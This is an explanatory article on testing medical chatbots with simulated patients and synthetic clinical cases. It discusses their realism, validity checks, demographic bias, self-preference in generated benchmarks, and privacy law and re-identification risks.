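| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulation correctly predicted that conversation would make it harder to identify the illness, but it predicted little more than half of the drop in accuracy. It predicted no drop for choice of care. One likely reason is that GPT-4o doesn't lose its medical knowledge when prompted to, so it can still pick out the symptoms worth mentioning and the chatbot's suggestions that fit.

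The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right care or none did. If each user had an independent 60 percent chance of being right, all ten would agree less than 1 percent of the time. Ten simulated users therefore provided little more information than one. People given the same scenario and chatbot often reached different answers.

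A simulation that overstated success could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people struggle with. To check, Bean and colleagues plotted the participants' accuracy on each scenario against the simulated users' accuracy. For choice of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated accuracy was 10 points higher, people's accuracy was about 3 points higher.

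A simulation can have a low slope and still predict which scenarios people will find harder. Suppose the simulated users scored 0 percent on five scenarios and 100 percent on the other five, while people scored 25 percent on the first five and 58 percent on the rest. The slope would be only 0.33, even though the simulation separated the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly. The real slopes also have wide margins of error, from ±0.25 to ±0.38, because there were only ten scenarios. So the simulation may have partly predicted how well people chose care. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative, so there is no sign that the simulation predicted how well people did.

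### Role-players and older models

None of the participants had the illness they described. They were paid £2.25 to describe symptoms they had read on a page, and may have put less effort into their messages than a frightened person would. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study with a similar design, warns that role-play lowers the stakes and may dampen emotion. A person who is ill can also answer questions that no scenario covers. But the participants had a clear written list of symptoms, which sick people don't have. This study therefore compares simulated users with people acting as patients, and real patients could do better or worse than either.

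Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three chatbots are now well behind current models. A newer model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. They tried only one kind of simulated user, prompted with a few sentences, and simulators have since become much more elaborate.

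### Scripts from medical schools and real consultations

A better script can improve a simulated patient. Medical schools already have many such scripts, written for standardized patients, the actors who play a case the same way for every student. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turned these kinds of teaching materials into a benchmark called MedSP1000, which has 1,638 cases and 24,602 scoring items, about 15 per case.

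An AI system divides each case into separate files, so the simulated patient has no access to the scoring items and the tested model starts with only the opening situation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro plays the patient. A second copy of it returns examination and test results and moves the case forward, for example when the patient gets worse. If the teaching materials contain no result for a test, the second copy reports that the result is missing instead of making one up.

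GPT-5.5 completed 60.4 percent of the scoring items, the most of any model, while the best specialized medical model completed 40.0 percent. The items can reveal specific mistakes. In a stroke case, GPT-5.5 correctly decided to give a clot-dissolving drug but gave 20 milligrams of a blood pressure drug when the scoring guide called for 10. In a case about diet in pregnancy, it took a detailed history but left the patient's last two questions unanswered. The 60.4 percent score is hard to judge without scores for doctors or students on the same cases.

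Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 of the cases and the resulting conversations, and 97.7 percent of their ratings of the conversations were 4 or 5 out of 5. They judged whether the simulation followed the teaching materials and made clinical sense, not whether real patients talk that way. Liang and colleagues describe the cases as "idealized teaching simulations".

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated patients on 417 real online consultations from China. It extracts what each patient asked, disclosed or corrected, and when, and the simulated patient raises the same points at suitable moments. One patient, recovering from kidney cancer surgery, asks whether postponing a scan could delay the discovery of a recurrence, then worries about radiation when the doctor proposes more frequent scans. *TeleMedBench* also transfers behaviour from these consultations to journal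 cases with similar symptoms. This makes the patient's concerns more realistic, but the real patients were talking to human doctors, and nobody knows what they would have said to a chatbot.

### Which human behaviour the simulators reproduce

Simulated patients mostly keep to the facts. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a judge model rated 96.6 percent of 8,210 medical details from simulated patients as accurate. By default, though, they tend to tell the doctor too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and a lack of variety as the most common problems.

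Designers can deliberately make simulated patients vague or have them leave out information. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator with six adjustable barriers to communication: poor memory, limited health knowledge, strong emotion, rambling, stigma and mistaken beliefs from the internet. A patient whose chest pain began on Tuesday morning might say "I don't know... maybe last week?", and another might deny drinking until the doctor asks sympathetically. With two barriers active, the diagnostic accuracy of seven open-weight models fell by 15 to 25 percentage points.

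VeriSim also checks every reply against the patient's record and rejects invented facts, so a simulated patient without diabetes cannot claim to take a diabetes pill. This keeps the test fair, because the tested model isn't penalized for relying on a false history. But real patients do give false histories. Mansouri and colleagues cite research showing that people merge separate episodes of illness and remember events that never happened, and the check would block many of these errors.

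Most simulators also leave out what the patient does with the advice. CRAFT-MD and VeriSim grade the tested model's diagnosis and don't check whether the patient understands it. In Bean's experiment, participants' answers left out about half of the relevant conditions that came up in conversation. A test that grades only the chatbot would miss these omissions even if its simulated patients described their symptoms exactly as people do.

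It is harder to make simulated patients varied than to make them vague. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to people in recorded conversations. The simulated patients wrote longer messages, resembled one another more and recovered too fast. Most had moved on from describing their problems by about the third turn, while over 40 percent of the people were still describing theirs after 16 turns. The people were crowd workers and actors, because real therapy transcripts are private. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses actors' conversations as its standard for the same reason.

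Readers often can't see these faults in individual replies. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), people who were asked to tell simulated patients' replies from real ones identified the simulated replies less often than they would have by guessing. Summary scores can hide faults too. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, a measure of depression. The two groups answered individual questions differently.

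### Similar success rates from unrealistic users

A simulator might behave unlike people and still predict how often a model succeeds with them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside medicine. It compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, using the same AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, gave their information too early and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people.

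Overall, the simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people, but some came close to the results with people. With tasks sorted by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

GPT-4o also played the patients in Bean's experiment, where it named relevant conditions at a rate at least 26 points higher than real people did. The task may explain the difference, because a customer's instructions state what the customer wants and the important details can be passed on without special knowledge, whereas a patient has to guess which symptoms matter. If so, a simulator that predicts results well for booking flights, or even appointments, could still fail for triage.

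### Searching for failures cheaply

Supporters can accept all this and still use simulated patients for stress tests, which only need to find mistakes such as the wrong drug dose in the MedSP1000 stroke case. Simulators also allow controlled comparisons. Mansouri and colleagues gave models the same cases with and without communication barriers and found that small models lost 1.4 times as much accuracy as large ones. The size of the loss depends on how severe the designers made the barriers, so it doesn't estimate the loss in a clinic.

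Failures found this way still need checking, because the simulator may have caused them, for instance by denying a symptom that its file did not mention. A model that fails with a cooperative, articulate patient will probably fail with some real patients too, but success is harder to interpret because the patient may just have been easy. Developers now also train clinical models on simulated patients, so mistakes in the simulation could cause mistakes in the models. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patients that a clinical agent learns from, and if those patients volunteer too much, the agent is less likely to learn to ask questions.

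The cost advantage of simulated patients also depends on how many conversations a tester needs. Bean's 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and data collection took under eight weeks. Recruitment, software and the doctors' time cost extra, and nobody would repeat the exercise for every small update to a model. But for a chatbot that millions of people will use, a developer could easily afford to search for failures with thousands of simulated patients and then test the final version with several hundred people.

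## How synthetic cases are generated and checked for clinical validity

Every simulated patient depends on a case file, and researchers increasingly have a language model write it. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation for Biomedical Research and Applications* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered 59 studies that used language models to produce synthetic medical data. Most of the studies produced data for training other models, but the methods are much the same for testing. Of the 59 studies, 43 relied on prompting and 33 had people check the results.

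### Drawing patients from a disease model

An older method uses a disease model instead of a language model. The disease model is a set of rules and probabilities for how common each disease is, whom it affects and how often it causes each symptom. A program picks a disease, then an age and sex, and then selects symptoms at random using the model's probabilities. Synthea, an open-source program, generates whole medical records from such rules. DDXPlus is a collection of 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with a disease, symptoms, a medical history and a list of alternative diagnoses.

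The reference answer is the disease that the program picked, so the diagnosis is never in doubt, but the symptoms may still not describe a believable patient. Suppose half of the patients with some disease have a fever, and the same half have chills. A program that draws the two symptoms independently will give both to only a quarter of its patients and just one to another half, even though no real patient has one without the other. A better model would link the two, but somebody has to know about the link and write it in. Bui Muti, Dulout and Fu (2026) similarly argue in *MedCase-Structured* that Synthea's fixed rules may miss complex or atypical patients.

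Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, reproduce a DDXPlus case of a patient with pneumonia. The patient's cough, rapid breathing and chills fit the diagnosis. The patient also has Parkinson's disease, asthma, heart failure, recent surgery, and small, itchy, peeling rashes in five places, including behind one ear and on one buttock. Such rashes are not a usual part of pneumonia, and a doctor could reasonably question why the case includes them.

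### Prompting with a diagnosis and a profile

In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025), May, Greß and colleagues began with a table of 240 invented patients with advanced lung cancer. Each row held 14 facts, such as mutations, treatments and survival. Two language models turned the rows into doctors' letters of 109 to 3,147 words, and an oncologist gave each letter a basic plausibility check.

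The row is the reference answer, but it stops being correct if the writing model omits a fact or adds one that changes the clinical picture. That can't have happened often here, because a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered 99.5 percent of the facts in batches of 40 letters, and a human reader recovered 98.0 percent. But these scores also suggest that the letters state their facts very plainly. The same model found only 87.7 percent of the entries in Hart and Bergamaschi's real pathology reports, although the tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

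The risk is greater when the specified answer is a judgement, as with the psychiatric vignettes whose urgency clinicians later disputed. Apartsin and Aperstein list other typical faults. Simple prompts tend to produce stereotyped phrasing, templates can make every document formulaic, and two models that play doctor and patient may drift towards easy cases. Developers often add a second model to critique the cases, as LiveClin's developers did, but it may miss errors if it has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote them.

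### Building a case from a theory of the disorder

A diagnosis specifies little about a patient, so a model given only a diagnosis tends to write an average patient. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, tried to avoid this by giving the model a theory of what keeps the disorder going. They used a well-known account of post-traumatic stress disorder with five components: the memory of the trauma, the triggers that bring it back, a sense of present danger, negative beliefs, and ways of coping that make matters worse. Arrows show which components contribute to which others. For example, one patient keeps checking the exits because they feel unsafe, and the checking maintains the fear.

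For each invented patient, a program chose the demographics and the type of trauma. It activated each component with a probability of 0.7, then each arrow between active components with the same probability. For each active component, it drew three statements from a pool of 403 that the researchers had derived from patients' disclosures. A language model checked the profile for contradictions, and the writing model produced a story of 500 to 700 words. The writing model then checked the story for every arrow and added a sentence for each missing arrow.

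The diagram of components and arrows is the reference answer. To check whether the vignettes reflected their diagrams, the researchers had another model read 330 vignettes without the diagrams and mark which of the 20 possible arrows each contained. It marked 75 percent of the arrows that were in the diagrams and 35 percent of those that were not. For vignettes written from the same statements but without a diagram, the two percentages were nearly equal. Two clinical raters read 150 vignettes and got similar results.

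So the diagram does shape the story, but I would not use it to mark answers about individual arrows.

 

A tested model could lose marks for reporting a link that the story contains. Some of the mismatch comes from the two raters, who also disagreed with each other fairly often. Oren and colleagues say that the theory does not cover complex forms of the disorder or culturally specific responses to trauma. All 500 of their invented patients scored above the usual threshold for the disorder, so the set cannot measure false alarms.

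### Altering an existing case

A tester can also start from a case with a known answer and change something that should not matter. The original answer still applies only if the change really doesn't matter.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) is built from 200 existing cases, some written by patients on Reddit and others by exam writers or GPT-4. A small model, Llama 3 8B, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added hedges ("kind of", "maybe") or exclamations ("wow"). GPT-4 turned other cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarized the patient's side. The originals and rewritten versions total 800 texts. Four models and 36 medical students judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers counted changes in the answers but did not mark the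 answers right or wrong.

Their summary prompt tells GPT-4 to alter nothing, but the example in the prompt changes a fact. The patient says "There's no mention of a family history" of heart disease, which becomes "There's no family history" in the sample summary, turning an unknown into a reassuring negative. The students recommended home care over 30 percent more often from summaries than from the original vignettes, and lost or altered facts are one possible reason.

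Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that gender and style affect models more than people. That conclusion rests largely on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the altered ones. The models almost never recommended home care, which limits how high they can score even if their answers are stable. A model that recommends home care for 2 patients in 100 and never changes an answer would score 0.14 bits, the highest possible score at that rate. Students who recommend home care for half of the patients and change one answer in ten would score 0.53 bits. The models' lower scores may therefore reflect how rarely they recommended home care rather than how often they changed their answers. A count of changed answers, which the researchers used for the conversations and summaries, would be easier to interpret.

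Zhang and colleagues make larger changes on purpose. Their system, DyReMe, looks up a disease that resembles the true one and uses it to add a misleading claim, such as a patient with sinusitis saying they are sure it is gum disease. It then rewrites the message in an invented person's way of talking, but leaves out the rest of that person's profile, because a detail such as a job in a mine would suggest lung disease. It also inserts a false health belief, and a validating model sends faulty drafts back for revision. GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 73.8 percent on the original cases to 67.7 percent on the altered ones.

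Part of that fall may come from rewrites that damaged the cases. In DyReMe's version of the pneumonia patient, the rashes come first, the chills are gone, and "rapid breathing and difficulty breathing" is now breathing that is occasionally "not very smooth". DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed pneumonia from the original but contact dermatitis from the rewrite. The answer key still listed pneumonia, although much of the evidence for it had disappeared. A physician in the ChatGPT Health replication rejected eight of 60 rewrites for similar reasons. Three doctoral students in clinical medicine gave 30 of DyReMe's questions an average rating of 3.89 out of 5, close to the 3.97 for a separate set of originals, but one of them gave at least six questions only a 2.

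### Turning case reports into coded records

Hospital software stores much of a patient's record as codes, and a model built into that software may have to read those codes. To create test cases in this form, Bui Muti and colleagues started with MedCaseReasoning, a set of about 14,500 diagnostic cases from published reports. They converted some of the cases into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records.

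To convert the text into a record, Claude Sonnet 4 first extracts the symptoms, results, drugs and history, and keeps the exact source words for each item. Software then checks the proposed codes against standard medical vocabularies: SNOMED CT for findings and procedures, LOINC for laboratory tests, RxNorm for drugs and CVX for vaccines. If a code does not match its description, the software looks for a better one and accepts, replaces or rejects the code according to how similar the meanings are. Claude next assembles the record. Software checks its structure and returns any errors to Claude, which has up to three attempts to fix them. Finally, the system deletes the diagnosis, and Claude searches the remaining text for abbreviations or remarks that would reveal it.

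One of the resulting patients is named "Synthetic Patient". The report's phrase "bullous rash on her left arm" has become a coded entry for a blistering eruption, accompanied by the original words.

After removing 12,783 cases that referred to imaging, the team had 1,706 left and reports valid records for 1,408 of them (82.5 percent). The finished set therefore holds about a tenth of the original collection. "Valid" means that the codes and structure passed the checks, not that a doctor confirmed the record. The errors included 183 invented laboratory codes and 126 invented drug codes. In another 103 instances, the text named only a class of drug, such as "oral antibiotics", which has no single code. Doctors often use such phrases, so a pipeline that rejects them will favour unusually precise cases.

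Three models then diagnosed the 95 test cases in both forms. The table shows their accuracy on plain text and then on the coded record, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% → 61.1% | 74.7% → 51.6% | 74.7% → 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% → 52.6% | 65.3% → 53.7% | 63.2% → 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 53.7% | 69.5% → 54.7% | 66.3% → 58.9% |

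Accuracy fell in all nine comparisons, by an average of 12 percentage points, or about 11 of the 95 cases. The comparisons all use the same cases, so they are not fully independent. Bui Muti and colleagues plausibly suggest that coded records are harder to reason over, but the conversion may also have lost facts, and hiding the diagnosis may have removed useful hints. The plain text comes from published reports, so a model might also recognize a case in its original wording but not in codes. Retesting the models on the coded records converted back into ordinary prose would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

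### One case through six checks

Suppose a tester asks a language model for a new version of the young woman with early ketoacidosis. The specification gives her age, her type 1 diabetes and the right advice, to go to an emergency department now. The model writes a nurse's note, a set of blood results and a message in the patient's own words. The flaws and figures below are invented.

A check for internal consistency looks for statements that contradict each other. In the draft, she injects insulin four times a day, but further down she has no long-term conditions. A second model or a simple program could catch this. Real notes also contain contradictions, so the tester might deliberately put one back, as long as the answer still holds.

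Physiological plausibility is about whether a body could produce these findings together. The draft gives a blood pH of 7.3, a bicarbonate of 18 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 25. Each number is believable in ketoacidosis, but the three are tied together by the equation

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure))

With a bicarbonate of 18 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 25, the pH is 7.48, which is slightly alkaline. A pH of 7.3 would need a pressure of about 38. Software would catch this inconsistency, which a doctor skimming the results could easily miss.

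In blind diagnosis, clinicians read the case without seeing the intended answer. For example, a patient's message mentions thirst, frequent urination and nausea but not her diabetes, and three of five doctors suspect an infection and suggest an appointment the next day. The case specification may describe the patient correctly, but the message leaves out information needed to reach the reference answer. If the tested model can ask questions, the doctors should be able to ask them too.

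In blind sorting, readers try to tell real notes from generated ones in a mixed set. They immediately spot a generated note that says "The patient is tolerating sips of water", because a nurse would type "tol sips". If readers did no better than chance, the generated notes would at least look real.

Checking whether symptoms appear at realistic rates takes many cases. The tester generates 200 versions and finds that 180 mention fruity breath, a textbook sign of ketoacidosis, compared with 50 of 200 real records of similar patients. Although no single version is wrong, the set as a whole makes the illness too easy to recognize.

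Finally, the tester runs four models on both the synthetic and the real cases to check whether the models rank in the same order on each set. Model A wrote the synthetic cases.

| Model | Synthetic cases | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 71% |
| B | 88% | 80% |
| C | 84% | 75% |
| D | 70% | 60% |

Model A ranks first on the synthetic cases and third on the real ones. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is 0.4, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) defines a simpler measure, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both sets, which here is four of six.

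### Why looking real is weaker evidence

Most people who use a test want to know which model is better, or whether a new version has improved. For that purpose, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats a correct ranking as the minimum requirement for a synthetic test, even if the scores are off. The cases need not look real to rank models correctly. If every model scored 20 points too high on them, the order would stay the same. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) shows mathematically that comparisons between models trained on synthetic data can also be correct when the synthetic and real data have different distributions.

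A pathologist would have immediately recognized Hart and Bergamaschi's fragments as synthetic, but testing on them still ranked the seven models correctly. A random ranking would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of being correct. Physicians found the Glianorex questions convincing, but the answer options revealed too much about which answer was correct.

Blind sorting is also easy to do badly. Clinicians thought a person had written 85 percent of the vignettes that Oren and colleagues generated from full diagrams, compared with 22 percent of those generated from demographics and trauma type alone. The diagrams made the vignettes more convincing. But all 1,600 ratings were of generated vignettes, so we can't tell how often the same clinicians would have called a human-written one artificial.

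If a set of cases is too easy, the models' scores bunch together and their ranking means little. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes such a set, written by GPT-4.1 mini, whose rank correlation with the human-written benchmark was 0.753. One likely reason is that some generators write long, detailed questions that are easier to answer. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how often a model will fail.

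The most awkward limit is that the check needs real cases, and testers often use synthetic cases because they have no real ones. If the database has only three usable records of a rare emergency, no ranking is possible, and blind diagnosis and plausibility checks are the best evidence available. A tester could still check the generator on a more common illness, assuming its faults are similar for both conditions.

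### Patients who fit the stereotype

In 2024, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write vignettes of patients with particular diseases. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that the model exaggerated real differences between groups, and that for some diseases almost all the patients were of one sex or race. It also describes repeating the test on a small open model, OLMo-7B, with 1,000 vignettes per disease. OLMo-7B overrepresented women among patients with multiple sclerosis and with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

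A generator that produces too few patients from one group can hide a model's failures in that group. Suppose that a quarter of the people with a disease are men, and that a model misses the disease in half of the men and none of the women. It misses 12.5 percent of real patients. If only 3 percent of the synthetic patients are men, the measured miss rate is 1.5 percent.

Models show similar tendencies on cases written by people. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used unpublished, clinician-written vignettes from 44 specialties. It reports a marked skew in psychiatry and attributes it to stereotypes in the training text, not to how common the disorders are in each sex.

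Choosing the demographics before the model starts writing lets researchers control how many cases each group gets. Oren and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of men and women and an even spread over eight regions of origin, though no real clinic has such a mix. The stories can still be stereotyped. When the models received only demographics and a type of trauma, they wrote much the same story for everyone with that trauma. Adding individual statements and a diagram made the stories more varied. The researchers did not test whether the wording contained stereotypes about particular groups.

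### Shorthand, noise and contradiction

Generated notes are often too clean, but this depends partly on the prompt. May and colleagues got their writing models to produce some 120-word notes full of abbreviations. They added contradictions in a separate step, altering 40 letters so that each contained a typing error, an ambiguity or contradiction, and a missing fact. Gemini could flag possible errors, but a person had to resolve the ambiguous ones.

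Noise can also change which model scores highest. In a study that Apartsin and Aperstein describe, a language model rewrote 1,200 clean symptom descriptions with repetition, asides and personal stories, and the researchers compared four small diagnostic classifiers. BERT ranked first on the clean descriptions, with 98.3 percent, but third under heavy noise, with 79.2 percent. FLAN-T5 rose from third to first because its score fell only from 97.1 to 87.1 percent. The noise was also synthetic, so the models might rank differently on descriptions from real patients.

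### Whether models do better on cases they wrote

A model might find its own cases easier than other models do. The best measurements of this effect come from outside medicine. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and general knowledge, then take all the tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven on the same test. This ratio was higher on a model's own tests than on human-written ones, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge. If the average accuracy is 60 percent, a difference of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

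Wrong answer keys accounted for 67 percent of the advantage in mathematics and 80 percent in general knowledge. If a model has a fact wrong, it will put the false answer in the key and give the same answer when tested. The model's choice of topics and writing style accounted for the rest of the advantage.

A model that writes the test cases gains a larger advantage when it also grades the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English, mostly from languages with little training text, such as Bemba. Each model ranked itself first of the three when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations. Writing the texts improved a model's average rank by 0.09 to 0.24 places when an independent program scored the translations, and by 0.26 to 0.55 places when the model also judged them.

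In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two Chinese models, DouBao and DeepSeek, each rewrote the same general medical cases and urology cases. Both models then diagnosed all of them.

| Cases | Rewritten by | DouBao's accuracy | DeepSeek's accuracy | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | DeepSeek | 25.98% | 29.20% | 3.22 points |
| General | DouBao | 22.66% | 26.45% | 3.79 points |
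| Urology | DeepSeek | 36.62% | 36.65% | 0.03 points |
| Urology | DouBao | 38.07% | 37.23% | −0.84 points |

If rewriting the cases gave DeepSeek an advantage, its lead should be larger on those cases. The lead was 0.6 points smaller on the general cases and 0.9 points larger on the urology cases, which is not a consistent advantage. The urology set has only 344 questions, so this comparison could have missed an advantage of a few points.

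DyReMe's design may explain the difference from the mathematics tests. It takes each diagnosis from the original case, so the generator's errors cannot enter the answer key. The risk is greater when a model writes a message to match a level of urgency, because the case then depends on what the model treats as urgent. In one of the studies that Apartsin and Aperstein describe, GPT-4o mini wrote messages as if from women recovering from a caesarean section, at four levels of severity, and then sorted them with 98 percent accuracy without any training examples. That accuracy may reflect skill at judging severity, or only the model's consistency with itself. But writing the cases does not guarantee a high score, since Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, scored only 0.29 out of 1 when it judged the urgency of patient messages it had written.

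Testers can exclude the model that generated the cases from the comparison, as May and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both did. Other models from the same developer may still benefit if they have similar tendencies. DyReMe's cases were generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the models tested on them included three others from OpenAI. Those three lost between 8 and 11 percent of their original scores, while other companies' models lost between 8 and 15 percent, so any advantage from sharing a developer with the generator was small.

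## What privacy permits, and whether synthetic cases avoid the problem

Privacy law limits who can use real patient cases, which are needed to check the cases a generator produces. A case that someone invents from scratch avoids these limits, but many generators learn from hospital records or rewrite them, so their output can reveal information about the patients.

### Legal routes to real cases

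In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share records without the patients' permission once it has de-identified them. *Erosion of Anonymity*, a guide by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes two ways to do this. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, exact dates, ages over 89 and most places smaller than a state. It must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what is left. A record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university would fail this condition, according to the health department's 2012 guidance. Under the other method, expert determination, a qualified expert has to conclude that the risk of identification is very small and document why.

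Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a record with a code in place of the patient's name is pseudonymous, and it is still personal data for anyone who can reverse the code. The regulation stops applying only when a record is anonymous, meaning that nobody could identify the patient by any means they are reasonably likely to use. What is reasonably likely depends on cost, time and available technology, so data that are anonymous today may not stay anonymous as software improves. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same pseudonymous data can be personal for the organization that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

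Another European law, the Health Data Space Regulation, lists testing algorithms as a permitted use of health data. From 2029, approved applicants are due to get access to most kinds of record inside secure computing environments, and they will be able to export only results that don't identify anyone.

Published case reports rely on patient consent. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to omit identifying details unless they are essential and the patient has agreed in writing. Authors must also show the manuscript to any identifiable patient. But patients consent to publication, and someone who signed in 2010 could hardly have had language models in mind. An open licence doesn't settle whether the patient would agree to this use, because it covers only the article's copyright.

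MIMIC, the Boston hospital database, is de-identified but not open to everyone. PhysioNet, which hosts it, requires researchers to take a course on research with human data and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone. The same terms apply to test cases made from the notes. In a 2023 notice, PhysioNet said the agreement rules out sending the text to ordinary online services such as ChatGPT. It directed researchers to cloud services that let them opt out of having the provider's staff review their data. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, accordingly ran GPT-3.5 on MIMIC notes through their university's HIPAA-compliant Microsoft service.

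### Five patients in a city of 500,000

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100,000. A city of 500,000 will have about five patients with it, and one of them is a 34-year-old woman. If the disease is equally common in both sexes and at every age up to 80, the chance that none of the other four is also a 34-year-old woman is

(159/160)⁴ = 0.975, or about 98 percent

Giving her age only as a ten-year band lowers that chance to 77 percent. Safe Harbor would remove the city but keep the state, her age, her sex and the diagnosis. In a state of 7 million people, about 70 would have the disease, and she would still have a 65 percent chance of being the only one of her age and sex. Removing the city may not help much if the database comes from a single hospital, as MIMIC does.

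Even if she is the only match, someone can name her only if they know who in the area has the disease, as a neighbour, an employer or a member of the same patients' group might. But official rules often restrict disclosure well before a description fits only one person. The US Medicare agency withholds any figure that describes fewer than 11 people, and *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI systems that consult outside models, uses the same cutoff to decide whether a patient is re-identifiable. By that cutoff, all five patients in the city would count as re-identifiable even without their age or sex.

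A tester could disguise a real patient by changing her age, if age has no bearing on the diagnosis. NOHARM similarly changed details of its consultations. But the features that make a rare case a good stress test, such as an odd combination of illnesses or an unusual reaction to a drug, are also the ones that people would recognize. Removing them makes the case easier or changes its answer.

Ordinary notes are distinctive too. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, analysed a large part of MIMIC's newest version and found that more than half of the notes contained a clinical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as medication, over 96 percent had a unique combination of terms. A combination that is unique in the database may not be unique in Boston, but someone who already knew a few details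 of a patient's stay could often use them to find the right note.

### Re-identifying notes with language models

Software that removes identifiers misses some of them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a neural network trained on one collection of notes found only 39 percent of the names in another, while dictionary-based tools found 97 percent. Even the human-checked answer keys for such tests can be incomplete. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a language model found identifiers that both the software and the answer keys had missed. But language models used to remove identifiers can also lose clinical information, a problem that *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) set out to measure.

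Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tried to identify patients from de-identified notes. They ran 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, through Philter, a widely used de-identification program. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. For each of about 17,000 test patients, the simulated attacker found everyone in the hospital's database who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

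BERT got the patient's sex right more than 99.7 percent of the time but was less accurate on the other facts. At best, the attacker picked the right person for 0.34 percent of patients, compared with 0.0091 percent when always guessing the most common answers. That is 37 times the rate from guessing, but still fewer than 60 of the 17,000 patients, and the attacker could not have told which picks were correct.

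Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34 percent to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This doesn't follow, because the same six facts would match far more people in a national database, and a random pick among them would be right much less often. But the experiment understates the danger to unusual patients, because the attacker used an old model and did not search the database by diagnosis or look anything up online.

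The researchers also tested how well a model could predict the patient's borough, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.59 from the diagnosis alone, 0.78 from the de-identified note and 0.83 from the original. De-identification therefore removed only about an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from identifiers that Philter missed, but the rest came from the medical and personal details that make a note useful.

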